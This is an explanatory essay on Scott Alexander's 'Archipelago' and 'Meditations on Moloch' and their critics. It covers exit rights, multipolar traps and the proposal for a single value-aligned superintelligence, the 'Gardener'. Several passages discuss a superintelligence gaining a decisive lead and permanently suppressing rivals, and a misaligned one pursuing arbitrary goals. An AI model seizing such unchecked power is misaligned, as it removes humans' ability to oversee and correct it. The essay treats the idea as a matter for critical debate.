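# Scott Alexander's Archipelago and Elua as ideals for a world after advanced AI

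## What is Archipelago, and would the right to leave protect the people in it?

Archipelago and Elua are two pictures of a good world that the American blogger Scott Alexander published in 2014. Archipelago is a world of voluntary communities, each with its own rules, under a common government that keeps the peace and guarantees everyone's right to leave. Elua is a god from Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novels whom Alexander uses to represent human values such as art, love and kindness. Later writers have used both as ideals for a world after advanced AI, but only the Elua essay is mainly about that future. Archipelago is political philosophy that mostly other writers have applied to AI. Alexander's essay on it mentions the subject only in a remark that life after the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would transform everything, will probably include something like virtual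 reality.

"Scott Alexander" is the pseudonym of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) reported in the *New Yorker*. Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and by 2020 had written several million words of essays, fiction and book reviews there. He now writes a successor, Astral Codex Ten. Many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong and Alexander's blogs whose members care about reasoning and about risks from AI, especially from superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Whoever directed such a system might be able to remake society, so the old question of what society to want has some practical importance.

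One way to set an ideal for the world after advanced AI is to describe a single good society and aim for it. Alexander has tried this too. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that he had spent thirteen years constructing a utopia called the Shining Garden of Kai-Raikoth. The alternative is to describe conditions in which many societies can exist side by side, and let the people who live in each one decide what it is like. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a framework a meta-utopia, and Archipelago is one.

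Two versions of the essay circulate, both dated 7 June 2014. The earlier version, Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), began with Nozick and an online role-playing game of Alexander's own, and had the absolute ruler of a surviving city send settlers into an empty world. In the later version, Alexander cut all this and replaced the ruler with a wizard who has a map. The quotations below come from the full copy of the later version in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014).

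### Two principles of harm

Liberals let people do as they like as long as they don't harm anyone else, so what they permit depends on what counts as harm. Under what Alexander calls the Strict Principle of Harm, only violence and theft count, so a tobacco billboard is allowed. But if more people smoke where there is a billboard than where there isn't, saying that they chose to smoke is an incomplete defense of the billboard. Alexander also gives an example from his own life. He was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving free donuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would eat some. Asking them to stop probably wouldn't have worked, and he would have come across donuts somewhere else anyway. He uses the example to show that what everyone around a person freely does can leave that person worse off by their own standards, though he doesn't propose a ban.

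The Loose Principle of Harm counts indirect damage of this sort as harm, which gives every faction a case against every other. One person wants to ban gay marriage because it will supposedly spread disease, and another wants to ban private schools because some preach against gay people. People can dispute the facts behind each demand forever, and meanwhile the stronger group gets its way. Freedom of religion stopped this kind of fight between Catholics and Protestants without anyone having to prove which church was right. Alexander wants something that would do the same for culture.

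*In Defense of Individualist Culture* collects findings suggesting that surroundings may influence people less than popular accounts claim. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, where a planted group gave obviously wrong answers, only 5% of subjects always went along with the group and 25% never did. Several famous results on willpower and unconscious influence have failed to replicate. This evidence weakens sweeping claims about the moral fabric of society more than it weakens the donut example, in which a dieter is tempted with no crowd present. And Archipelago only requires that some people would live better in particular surroundings and would choose them if they could.

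### What UniGov does

In the later version, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to form a self-sustaining colony. Paleoconservatives start communities that permit only wholesome films, and social-justice activists start communities where nobody uses slurs. Followers of Ayn Rand live by the Strict Principle of Harm, and some dieters start a community with no open donut boxes. Each community has a charter stating its ideals and its form of government, which can be an absolute monarchy as readily as a direct democracy.

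UniGov is the common government over these communities. It keeps a military, to which every community contributes, and uses it against anyone who invades a neighbour. Alexander describes this as the military's only job, but he then also has it stop communities from emitting carbon that would ruin others. This is part of UniGov's role in controlling externalities, the harms that one community's activity does to the rest.

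UniGov protects each community's choice of how much outside information to admit. For example, nobody may import televisions into a community that wants no television, or broadcast media that objectify women to one that has rejected such media. This provision deals with the billboard and the donuts. It also gives a community's leaders considerable control over what members know, and most of UniGov's remaining duties exist to limit the harm this control can cause.

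Alexander considers the hardest case, a child born under a charter that her parents agreed to but she did not. Some conservative Christians, tired of a secular world, found Christiantopia and are happy there. A couple have a daughter, who grows up to be an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she decides to leave, she can walk to a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket, and the next day an aircraft takes her to Lesbiantopia. If anyone blocks her way to the embassy, threatens her family or coerces her in the slightest, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field."

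That may not help a daughter who is too young to know there is somewhere to go, or who has learned to think of herself as evil or of leaving as a betrayal. So UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher into every community. Every child must take a class that covers the other communities, gives a basic and unslanted view of the world, and tells her where to find the nearest UniGov representative. The list of destinations starts with the capital, an inoffensive, neutral place run by UniGov, and ends with a reminder that anyone who gathers enough support can get a ship and found a new community.

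UniGov's last duty is to discourage people from taking financial advantage of a community and then leaving. Parents might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. UniGov could make them keep paying higher taxes to that community. Alexander recognises that the daughter who left Christiantopia would then be subsidising it, so he suggests that the extra tax go to UniGov instead, purely as a deterrent. Somebody would still have to decide which departures are exploitative, and the tax would make leaving more expensive for anyone whose departure was judged to be so.

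The daughter in this example has a weaker guarantee than it first seems. Communities may restrict immigration, so Lesbiantopia could turn her down, and only the capital has promised to take everyone. UniGov therefore guarantees her only a journey out and a place in the capital. If no other community accepts her, how much her right to leave helps her depends on the quality of life in the capital, and Alexander writes very little about that. He also sets no age at which a child may ask to leave, and he concedes that the problem of children has "no perfect, elegant solution".

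### Nozick's framework and Yarvin's Patchwork

Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, remained best known for the libertarian doctrine of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. The book's third and last part is about his framework for utopia. Scholars have mostly written about the first two parts, according to *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009) by A Thousand Nations, but Max Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, considers the third Nozick's most important contribution.

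Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, with any people in it, but they all have the same power. Anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and go there. Your world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine a world they would prefer that would itself survive under this rule. No smaller group in a stable world could do better by leaving together, because it would already have left. You therefore cannot build a stable world around people you exploit, since they would take their contributions elsewhere. Game theorists call a condition similar to this kind of stability the core.

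Real people cannot create neighbours at will, and learning about other places and moving to them takes time and money. Nozick's approximation is a minimal state that protects everyone against force, theft and fraud and lets people found, join and leave communities as they wish. The framework has to be libertarian, but the communities within it can be communist or puritan. He too saw that children would somehow have to learn what alternatives exist, and that their home community might object.

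Alexander calls UniGov "the perfect minarchist night watchman state", a state that does nothing except prevent force. He acknowledges that its rules on children and taxes are exceptions, but they are large ones. Nozick held that taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour, and he would hardly have accepted a levy on people who move, let alone the redistribution between communities that Alexander adds later. Archipelago keeps Nozick's structure but gives the central government a much larger role.

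In Patchwork, Curtis Yarvin, who then blogged as Mencius Moldbug, imagined a world of many small states, each owned by a company that runs it for profit. Residents have no vote but may leave, so the owners treat them well to keep them as customers. In the earlier version of his essay, Alexander described this as the same utopia reached from conservative principles, and Cave Complex published both proposals in the collection *Patchwork, A Reader*. The difference that matters most to the daughter is that Patchwork has no UniGov to protect the right to leave. Only the owner's interest in revenue protects it, and an owner who enjoys domination more than revenue can stop residents from leaving.

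### Why Alexander calls it a leftist utopia

Libertarians can claim Archipelago for its freedom, and conservatives for its close communities. Alexander argues that it is also a liberal idea, and even a left-wing one. Liberals already settle differences by letting individuals live by their own values, and Archipelago extends that rule to whole communities. It also gives groups a way to live by demands that the majority will never grant. For example, activists who want people to stop discussing diet and exercise in public have little hope of persuading a whole country, but they could found a town where people follow that rule.

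His main reason is that victims of oppression should be able to leave instead of waiting for it to end. People on the left tend to see oppression as built into the structure of a society and very hard to remove. Alexander points to the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America, the Black Americans who left the South, and the gay people who moved to friendlier cities. He also expects the right to leave to help those who stay, because an employer whose workers have gone to the communally owned factory down the road will have to allow a union.

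This last argument holds only if oppressors need the people they oppress. A reader of Astral Codex Ten has pointed out that after advanced AI, most people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour, so only politics and law would set their incomes. A ruler who doesn't need workers loses nothing when they leave. The daughter would still have her ticket, but her departure wouldn't pressure Christiantopia to treat the next daughter better.

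### Would people use the right to leave?

Alexander himself doubted that the right to leave would protect people. Americans can get a passport cheaply, and Canada is close, rich, mostly English-speaking and governed in ways that many of them say they prefer, yet hardly any move there. The fifty states differ in taxes, schools and gun laws, and moving between them takes a car and a rented room, but few people move for political reasons. Friends, family, jobs and property keep them where they are. Alexander asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" There is also no empty land left to settle. He concludes that Archipelago is a pure case to measure the real world against rather than a practical solution, though he thinks it worth moving somewhat in its direction.

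The evidence from Canada is weaker than it looks, because Americans who complain about taxes are not suffering much. The migrations Alexander cites in the essay's favour involved people who had far more to escape. His examples suggest that a right to leave most helps desperate people who know of somewhere better, and does little about ordinary unhappiness.

The right to leave can also be hard to use when nobody applies any force. One reader of Astral Codex Ten observed that people raised Amish may leave, but that they give up nearly everyone they know and enter the outside world with an education that did not prepare them for it. Another replied that those who decline baptism are not shunned. In the comments on *Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, a LessWrong post by a member of that church, former Mormons complained about the pressure the church puts on members. The member who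 wrote the post said that people who leave lose friends mostly because they no longer meet every week. UniGov could burn a city for threatening the daughter's family, but Alexander does not say whether it could punish her family for never speaking to her again. If such shunning is coercion, UniGov must tell people whom to befriend, and if it isn't, Christiantopia keeps a powerful and legal means of holding on to her.

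### Segregation and unequal wealth

Free association would allow white separatists to live apart, and Alexander accepts this. He argues that Black people gain nothing from having them as neighbours. He says segregation in the American South was oppressive because white people kept the communities separate only until they wanted something from the Black one, and because a white government divided the resources. In Archipelago, each community would have its own government, and integrationists would have integrated communities. Richer communities would pay taxes to support poorer ones, and a strong central government would ruthlessly stop any community from hurting another. He also mentions reparations for those who start with less. He is confident that every Black Southerner of the time would have taken this deal, but he offers no evidence, and some would surely have preferred equal rights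 in the towns where they already lived.

This answer depends heavily on redistribution, which the essay mentions only in a parenthesis near the end and does not include among UniGov's original duties. In *Re Re Re Pritchard on Liberal Happiness* (2026), Alexander endorsed redistribution but argued that it can achieve only so much. He estimated that putting all American billionaire wealth into a fund for the poorest fifth would raise their household income from about $20,000 to between $25,000 and $30,000. A poor community would be better off with that money but still poor. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a further danger, that the distribution of wealth at the singularity might stay fixed afterwards, leaving those who enter without capital permanently poor. A single payment at the founding would then not be enough, and UniGov would have to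 keep redistributing indefinitely and have the power to do so.

### The case against, on LessWrong

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, posted on LessWrong by a pseudonymous reader, is the longest attack on the essay. The critic objects first that a utopia has to apply to our world, and that the wizard's blank slate prevents any lesson from carrying over. In the comments, one reader answered that no model transfers completely and that a good one picks out the dimensions that matter. Another used Archipelago to judge the direction of political changes, and said that California or Texas seceding would be a step towards it. The critic replied that compulsory training would make sense in a world where all dogs stand seven feet tall, but that nothing would follow about our dogs.

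Alexander had already said he wasn't offering a practical blueprint, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to him. The reply about the dogs does apply to his advice to become more like Archipelago "on the margin". His example is a conservative Christian law school in Canada, which a province wanted to refuse accreditation because of its rules on sex. The students are adults with dozens of other law schools to choose from, so the case for leaving the school alone is strong. But a closed religious settlement full of children also resembles Archipelago, without the embassy, the teacher and the free ticket. Moving part of the way towards the ideal can therefore create closed communities without ever adding the protections.

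The critic also predicts that the communities would not hold together. People who quarrel or face punishment would sail off and start again, until most communities had one or two members. The wizard partly prevents this by giving ships only to groups that can sustain themselves. But the critic argues that this condition creates another problem, because a self-sustaining community has to be large, and people will put up with oppression in a place that makes the goods they need. Trade between communities would reduce this dependence, but Alexander says almost nothing about trade.

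Alexander doesn't say who would serve in UniGov, command the military, or write the compulsory lessons. He gives no checks on its power and imagines that everyone is patriotic about it and happy to pay its taxes. The critic calls this taxation without representation. This is the most damaging objection in the post, because every protection the daughter has comes from UniGov, but none of the replies really addresses it.

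The post ends with a deliberately hostile reading, in which the islands become a place to put people the economy no longer needs, so that they can live happily without disturbing anyone else. Alexander did not intend this, but UniGov's rules would permit it.

### Why so few people form communities

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2025, in a post the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as *Slightly contra Fukuyama on liberal communities*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberalism is compatible with strong communities because it lets people form their own. In Alexander's paraphrase, liberalism is a platform on which Christians can have their church and communists their commune. This is very close to Archipelago, but without separate islands. Alexander thought it was a great answer in theory but doubted that it works in practice, since the average person has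 "a church they don't attend" and otherwise consumes whatever the market supplies.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten took his explanation to be mainly that people have to live where the jobs are, and many thought it was incomplete. One reader in Israel, who shares the rationalists' outlook, could earn more in the Bay Area but stays away because of family, friends and language. Another observed that people's friends rarely share all their commitments, so joining one community completely means dropping most of the others. Some said that community is hard work, and several blamed American housing law, which forbids many landlords from choosing tenants by religion or race, though others listed exemptions for private clubs and small owner-occupied buildings.

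There may also be more close-knit communities than Alexander can see. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Highlights From The Comments On Liberalism And Communities* (2025) quotes a reader who belongs to a foam-sword-fighting club. Its members practise together twice a week, spend their evenings together and mostly marry one another, but an acquaintance would know only that the reader does some kind of sword fighting at weekends.

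In the same follow-up, Alexander asked why no entrepreneur gets rich by selling membership in better communities, if such communities are possible. A reader of Astral Codex Ten answered that members of a community keep owing each other things, while a sale settles what the buyer and seller owe. If so, more money will not necessarily produce more communities, and readers disagreed about what a very rich future would do. A member of a committed church wrote under the original post that full-time jobs and small budgets keep the congregation from founding the school it wants, and that a guaranteed income would let it build the community it has in mind. Others replied to the follow-up that people form close ties because they need one another to get by, and that most will stop bothering once they don't.

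## Why does "Meditations on Moloch" want one power in charge, and what is Elua?

Archipelago depends on UniGov, one government strong enough to overrule every community. Later that summer, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander made a much more general argument for putting one power in charge. He argued that competition will eventually destroy everything people value, and that only a power without rivals can prevent this.

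Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch is a monstrous god of prisons, armies and banks. He uses it as a metaphor for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates the result. For example, he imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against it. Every citizen could hate both rules and still obey them, because each fears being killed by the others for disobeying.

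### A thousand fish farms

Alexander gives a more realistic case in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, an earlier critique of libertarianism that he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017 with a note that it no longer fully reflected his views. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste fouls the water enough to cost every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

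Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses only the dollar that his own waste costs him, so he now earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others start to copy him. When *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. A farmer therefore gains $299 by switching off, no matter how many others have done so. Once 400 farmers have switched off, they each earn $600, less than the $700 they would earn if everyone had kept filtering, and those who still filter earn $300. The remaining farmers still gain by switching off, so eventually they all do, and nobody earns anything.

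The farmers could sign a pact, but each would do best by being the only one who didn't join. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste would drift between them. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. On these figures, a reliably enforced fine of $300 a month would be enough.

Alexander calls this kind of situation a multipolar trap. Competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value, but once they have all done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and colleges that students attend mainly to impress employers. In another, rats colonise an island and live pleasantly, making art, until there are too many rats for the food supply. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members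 starve, so after enough generations no rat makes art.

The rats are in a worse position than the fish farmers. One farmer who never filters costs each of the others a dollar a month, which they can afford, but one sect of rats that never makes art will eventually take over the island, no matter how much the other rats love art or how well they treat one another.

### Why people still have art

If competition always worked as it does on the island, people would have given up art long ago. Alexander lists four things that have prevented this, and he expects technology to weaken all of them.

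Spare resources are one restraint on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar time of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. Physical limits are another restraint. A slaveowner who doesn't feed his slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible has to wait nine months for each one. Both restraints would fail if people could copy minds as they copy files. The population could then grow fast enough to use up any surplus, and the new workers would need neither food nor sleep.

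Markets and elections also protect human values, because companies have to please customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters. Alexander thinks this protection is fragile. A coffee plantation will use a pesticide that makes its customers sick if they can't find out, and once a robot picks coffee more cheaply than people do, the owner no longer has to care what the pickers want. He expects that machines will eventually do every job better and more cheaply than humans, which would leave most people unable to sell their labour and with little money to spend. They could still vote, but he expects propaganda to improve faster than people's ability to see through it.

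That leaves coordination, which for Alexander means an agreement plus some way to enforce it. Governments enforce agreements with laws and police, and students do it by shunning a classmate who cheats. The internet helps people organise, but it also lets them trade in ways no one can trace or stop, and Alexander predicts that people will regret this after a few incidents with bioweapons or nanotechnology. Coordination also works only when the people coordinating hold more than half of the power, and they would not hold that much against a superintelligence.

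Alexander describes two ways this could end. In the first, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and destroys everything else in the process. In the second, which Hanson has described without considering it a nightmare, copied human minds compete and can edit themselves as they like. Minds that remove their desire for love or philosophy would outcompete those that keep it. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Alexander fears that competitors might eventually give up consciousness too, leaving a rich economy with nobody to enjoy it.

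### The argument for a Gardener

Alexander doesn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. In intense competition, those who give up other values for an advantage displace those who don't.
2. The things that now restrain this will fail as technology advances.
3. So unless something ends the competition, people will lose everything they value.
4. A group can't escape on its own, because outsiders will still compete with it. Only a power over everyone can end the competition.
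5. The first superintelligence could become such a power and stay in that position permanently.
6. If it shared human values, it would let them flourish.
7. People should therefore try to make the first superintelligence one that shares human values.

The opposite of a trap, Alexander writes, is a garden, so he calls this power a Gardener.

Step 4 is Alexander's answer to Warg Franklin, a neoreactionary, one of a group of writers who want strong authority in place of democracy. Franklin hoped to build a small walled garden whose rulers would keep markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under control. Alexander admired the analysis but thought the garden would fail. A society that bans dangerous research and makes business serve human needs will still have neighbours that do neither. It can lose to them, become like them, or spend more and more on its wall. The communities of Archipelago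 are also walled gardens. UniGov protects them from invasion and unwanted broadcasts, but none of its original duties protect them from a neighbour that works harder and grows richer.

For step 5, Alexander relies on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine smarter than its designers could design a machine smarter than itself, and so on. Alexander expects this loop to run so quickly that one system ends up far ahead of the rest of civilization and can permanently suppress every rival. If several competitors were likely to go through the loop at once, he writes, "we would be super-doomed." The argument therefore depends on one system getting a decisive lead and having the right values. If it gets the lead without the right values, the result may be Yudkowsky's paper clips.

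### What Elua stands for

The Gardener is a power, and Elua represents the values it is supposed to serve. Alexander describes Elua as the god of flowers, free love and everything soft and fragile, and of art, science, philosophy and civilization. The other gods think he is weak because he commands no monsters, yet he has somehow survived. Alexander concludes that only another god can kill Moloch, and that the god on humanity's side needs help. In literal terms, this means people should build a superintelligence that cares about what Elua represents.

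Alexander gives no procedure for deciding what to do when people disagree about that list. His traps hardly require one, because the people in them mostly want the same thing, as all thousand fish farmers want clean water. He also rightly expects few objections to the modest utopias he suggests, such as a world where every army is half its present size or one where all hospitals can read each other's records. But a Gardener in charge of the whole universe would also have to deal with matters on which people want different things.

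Alexander says he saw Moloch in Las Vegas while looking down at the city from a tall building. He found it glorious that people could create such a place and shameful that they did, and he wondered whether any philosophy on Earth would endorse it. Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, replied that many people enjoy wasting their money in Las Vegas and that even a utilitarian would find it hard to make a case against the place. Whether the Gardener should close the casinos depends on the pattern, since Alexander writes that a gardener removes "elements that do not conform to the pattern", but he doesn't say who decides on it. The founders of Christiantopia, for example, would probably not choose a pattern based on Elua, a god of free love.

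### Are people as selfish as the traps require?

In a long reply on Nintil in December 2015, Artir objects to the argument as a whole, saying that niceness has a chance if people are even 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. In the country of electric shocks, someone would eventually say over dinner that the rules are absurd. The rules would require the family to kill the speaker, but they wouldn't, and the idea would spread from one household to the next until nobody enforced the rules. This assumes that no relative would inform on the speaker, which is doubtful in such a country. Artir has better evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Real prisoners who play it often cooperate.

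Slight altruism would not save the lake, though. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farmers $999 in total. If he valued each dollar of theirs at five cents of his own, he would count their loss as about $50 and still switch off. He would keep the filter running only if he valued each of their dollars at about 30 cents or more.

Artir's own solution for the lake is a contract that binds nobody until everyone has signed it. Each farmer then chooses between earning $700 a month by signing and earning nothing by refusing. A court fines anyone who signs and then cheats. One farmer could still refuse to sign unless the other 999 each paid him some amount *P*. He would earn 700 + 999*P* dollars and each of the others would earn 700 − *P*, so they would still gain by paying him anything below $700 each. Artir would let the courts decide whether this farmer had any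 right to pollute.

This solution still needs enforcement, since the court has to enforce the contract. It is an objection to step 4, the claim that the enforcer must have power over everyone. Artir distinguishes a government, which is comprehensive and beyond challenge, from governance, which many smaller institutions can provide for particular problems. Artir thinks a world full of such institutions, together with some altruism, is a better candidate for Elua than a benevolent superintelligence.

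Artir agrees that Alexander's conclusion follows from his premises, and doesn't solve the problems of copied minds and hostile superintelligence. He says only that laws could make copied minds respect other people's rights, as laws make people do now. That may be difficult because, as with Alexander's rats, a few who ignore the rules could multiply until they outnumber everyone else, so somebody would have to enforce the rules on all of them. Artir's reply is a good reason not to want a single ruler for every problem like the lake's today, but a much weaker reason to think people could manage without a Gardener later.

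### Is competition as intense as Alexander thinks?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes how widely step 1 applies. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he finds that nearly all fourteen examples turn out much better in practice than Alexander's reasoning would suggest. Coffee doesn't routinely contain poison, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on defense, the opposite of what an arms race would produce.

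Mowshowitz thinks people who despair about Moloch are treating the world as if it were perfectly competitive. In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter, and everyone has full information, so prices fall until they only just cover costs. A company in such a market can't afford to be kind. But actual companies usually have some room to choose, and so do governments and families. Mowshowitz also asks how Elua keeps winning, which Alexander addressed in only a few lines.

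Mowshowitz's examples usefully correct the essay's gloom about the present, but they don't refute its forecast. Alexander had already said that people live in an unusually good time and explained why he expected it to end. Mowshowitz concedes that this record of success "won't cut it against an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or any other very strong optimiser. He and Alexander agree that such a system would tend to take resources away from everything it wasn't optimising for, including things people value.

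Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned step 2 soon after the essay appeared. His *Moloch* (2014) points out that competition destroys a value only if competitors can trade it away. If a politician can win on appearance alone, elections will get rid of substance. But if winning takes at least some of both, because different voters demand different things, some substance will survive however hard the candidates compete. He also argues that technology brings better information, which makes it harder to hide that a pesticide is poisonous. This is a fair answer to the pesticide example, but it doesn't help the coffee pickers, because the plantation owner can replace them with robots openly.

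Armstrong also proposes a better version of Hanson's future. If people could build workers from parts of copied minds, without destroying anyone or making anything conscious, humans could own the economy while these workers ran it. He thinks a little coordination might be enough. It would at least have to stop anyone from using conscious workers if those turned out to be cheaper.

### Does a ruler escape competition?

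Before he gets to superintelligence, Alexander considers a king as an older kind of gardener. He writes that a king has permanently won every competition, so he alone can set everyone else's incentives without having any of his own. Alexander doesn't recommend monarchy, because the king might be a tyrant like Stalin, and he describes the choice between tyranny and failed coordination as a really hard problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since raised his own worries about concentrated power.

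Several readers denied that kings are free from competition. A king needs generals and officials to carry out his orders, and he has to keep them loyal or they will replace him. One reader thought dictators differ from elected leaders mainly in how few people they have to satisfy. On this view, Stalin was competing all his life. Artir adds that kings also compete with other kings, so even in theory only a monarch of the whole world could be free of Moloch.

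This is a strong objection to human monarchy, but it does less damage to step 5. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and weapons wouldn't need loyal generals, and if it had no rivals it wouldn't need to keep up with anyone. But until then, its builders would be competing with other builders under exactly the pressures Alexander describes, and they might well take less care over its values to finish first. Step 6 is therefore most at risk before the Gardener exists.

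A power over everyone also doesn't have to be a ruler. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) uses "singleton" for a single agency at the top of the world, and a friendly superintelligence is only one possibility. Another is that all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values. A third is a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, so that it enforces itself once enough people have adopted it. A code like this would meet the requirement in step 4 without anyone putting a machine in charge. It would have to be extremely reliable, though, because a few minds that rejected it and copied themselves quickly could bring the problem back.

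### Cooperation out of competition

Alexander later told a more hopeful story in the fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else shows the creatures flowers and dolphins, but they tell her that they can't disobey their maker. So she makes cooperation the best way to obey. Single cells join into bodies, which reach new islands and multiply far more than the cells that stayed in the swamp. Later, animals form packs, and human tribes join into civilizations that grow rich through trade. Eventually people keep nothing of the nature that the Goddess of Cancer gave them, and they spread from Earth to the stars.

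This contradicts step 1, at least as a general rule. On the rats' island, whoever gives up the most for an advantage wins. In the fable, creatures that work together beat creatures that don't, and they get art and friendship in the process. A fable isn't evidence, but trading civilizations and bodies made of cooperating cells do exist.

In the story, cooperation wins because groups that cooperate defeat or outgrow groups that don't. Each time, fighting starts again, either within the groups, as tumours or theft, or between them, as war. A civilization that included everyone would have no rivals, so it would lose this reason to stay cooperative, and anyone who cheated within it could still gain. Alexander avoids this problem by changing human nature. He also gives the future another safeguard, so even his most optimistic account of competition ends with somebody in charge. The last vision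 that the Goddess shows people is of billions of different beings "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels".

By 2020, Alexander saw some value in competition. In *Studies On Slack*, published that year, he used "slack" to mean freedom from competitive pressure and argued that a species improves fastest somewhere between total competition and none. He called Moloch and slack complements and wrote that neither is stronger than the other, whereas he had earlier wanted to kill Moloch. A Gardener who followed the later essay would leave some competition in place, and would have to decide how much, over what, and what should happen to the losers.

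## Can one ruling power protect many ways of life?

Archipelago needs a government, UniGov, that no community can defeat, but Alexander says little about how it would stay that strong. In the Moloch essay he describes a power that would be strong enough, but says little about how it should treat people who disagree about how to live. If one power could fill both roles, each essay could supply what the other leaves out.

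### The game behind Archipelago

Archipelago began as an online game whose rules dealt directly with the problem of strength. In the earlier version of the essay, Alexander recalls ten years in Micras, where players invented countries that shared one world. Some players wanted knights and wizards, others wanted modern states with steel quotas, and others wanted mile-long starships. Nobody could explain why the countries with starships hadn't invaded the ones that fought on horseback.

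In 2011 Alexander started again with a new story. A transhuman goddess wipes out civilization, and her human viceroy gathers the survivors under a world government called Archipelago. Any group with a coherent philosophy can apply for a homeland and name the level of technology and magic it thinks best for human flourishing. The government encloses the homeland in a field that holds it at that level, and keeps every other group out.

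When Alexander rewrote the essay, he dropped the field. He sets no limit on the technology that communities may develop, and UniGov's army consists of whatever the communities contribute. A community that built a superintelligence first could probably defeat that army. Like any walled garden, a community could also lose to its neighbours without being invaded. To prevent such defeats, UniGov would have to restrain everyone's technology, as the goddess did, or keep better AI than any community had. Either measure would make it close to a Gardener.

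The game also gives a small example of what people might dislike about such a ruler. Alexander granted himself absolute power, while another player was elected as the democratic figurehead. About two dozen people joined, and they founded societies ranging from liberal democracies to tribes of violent cannibals. The game faded after about a year. A couple of important players left and the older game revived, but Alexander admits he had also tried to shape the backstory more than some people were comfortable with.

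Competition could continue under a strong government. Robin Hanson, replying to Alexander in Overcoming Bias' *Earth*, observes that cooperative and competitive systems are often nested, and that he and Alexander disagree about the outermost one. In Archipelago the outermost system is cooperative, and communities compete for residents inside it. Hanson objects that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that competition would make people's descendants give up everything they value. If Hanson is right, the case for a Gardener is much weaker, but Archipelago would still need a government that could stop invasions.

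### Removing what does not fit, or leaving it alone

The Gardener removes whatever doesn't fit its pattern, while UniGov lets each community live by its own charter. Suppose a ruling power scores every possible use of Christiantopia's island by how well it serves human values. It gives Christiantopia 90 points and a town of artists 91. A power that maximises the score will replace Christiantopia, even though its residents are happy and the difference is tiny. A power that only keeps the peace and makes sure people can leave has no reason to compare the two. It forbids certain acts, such as invading a neighbour or blocking the daughter's way to the embassy, and leaves alone any community that commits none of them.

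A maximiser might also give weight to self-government, since most people value running their own lives. If it added 20 points for every community that governs itself, Christiantopia would score 110 and survive. But its survival would depend on the size of that bonus, and the maximiser would still end it for any use of the island worth 111 points.

Alexander's wording could describe either kind of power. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, Alexander says he would like humans to rule the universe, or "something that respects humans, or at least gets along with humans". A power could respect humans by letting them live as they choose. But Alexander goes on to say that the Gardener should optimise for human values, as a maximiser would.

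The two essays would be compatible if the Gardener enforced only the rules of UniGov. This is an interpretation, as Alexander doesn't propose it in either essay.

### Could UniGov be neutral?

Alexander set a demanding standard for any such government. In the later version, as copied on Slate Star Codex Abridged, he writes that liberalism works only when everyone can see that a neutral principle binds all sides. That principle can't be the Bible, *Atlas Shrugged*, or anything else that seems to let one philosophy judge the others.

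UniGov would first have to decide what counts as harm between communities. Carbon emissions are a fairly easy case, because the communities they threaten can point to physical damage. But suppose one community raises animals in cages and its neighbours consider this torture. UniGov could either do nothing, which treats the animals as the farmers' own business, or step in and impose the neighbours' morality. The quarrel over the Loose Principle of Harm would start again between communities, with UniGov as judge.

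The compulsory class for children has a similar problem. Parents who believe that their daughter will lose her soul if she leaves the faith would have some reason to see UniGov as an "evil atheist conglomerate trying to steal their kids away", though Alexander imagines that Christians won't. A lesson that tells her how to reach Lesbiantopia seems neutral only to people who already think the choice should be hers.

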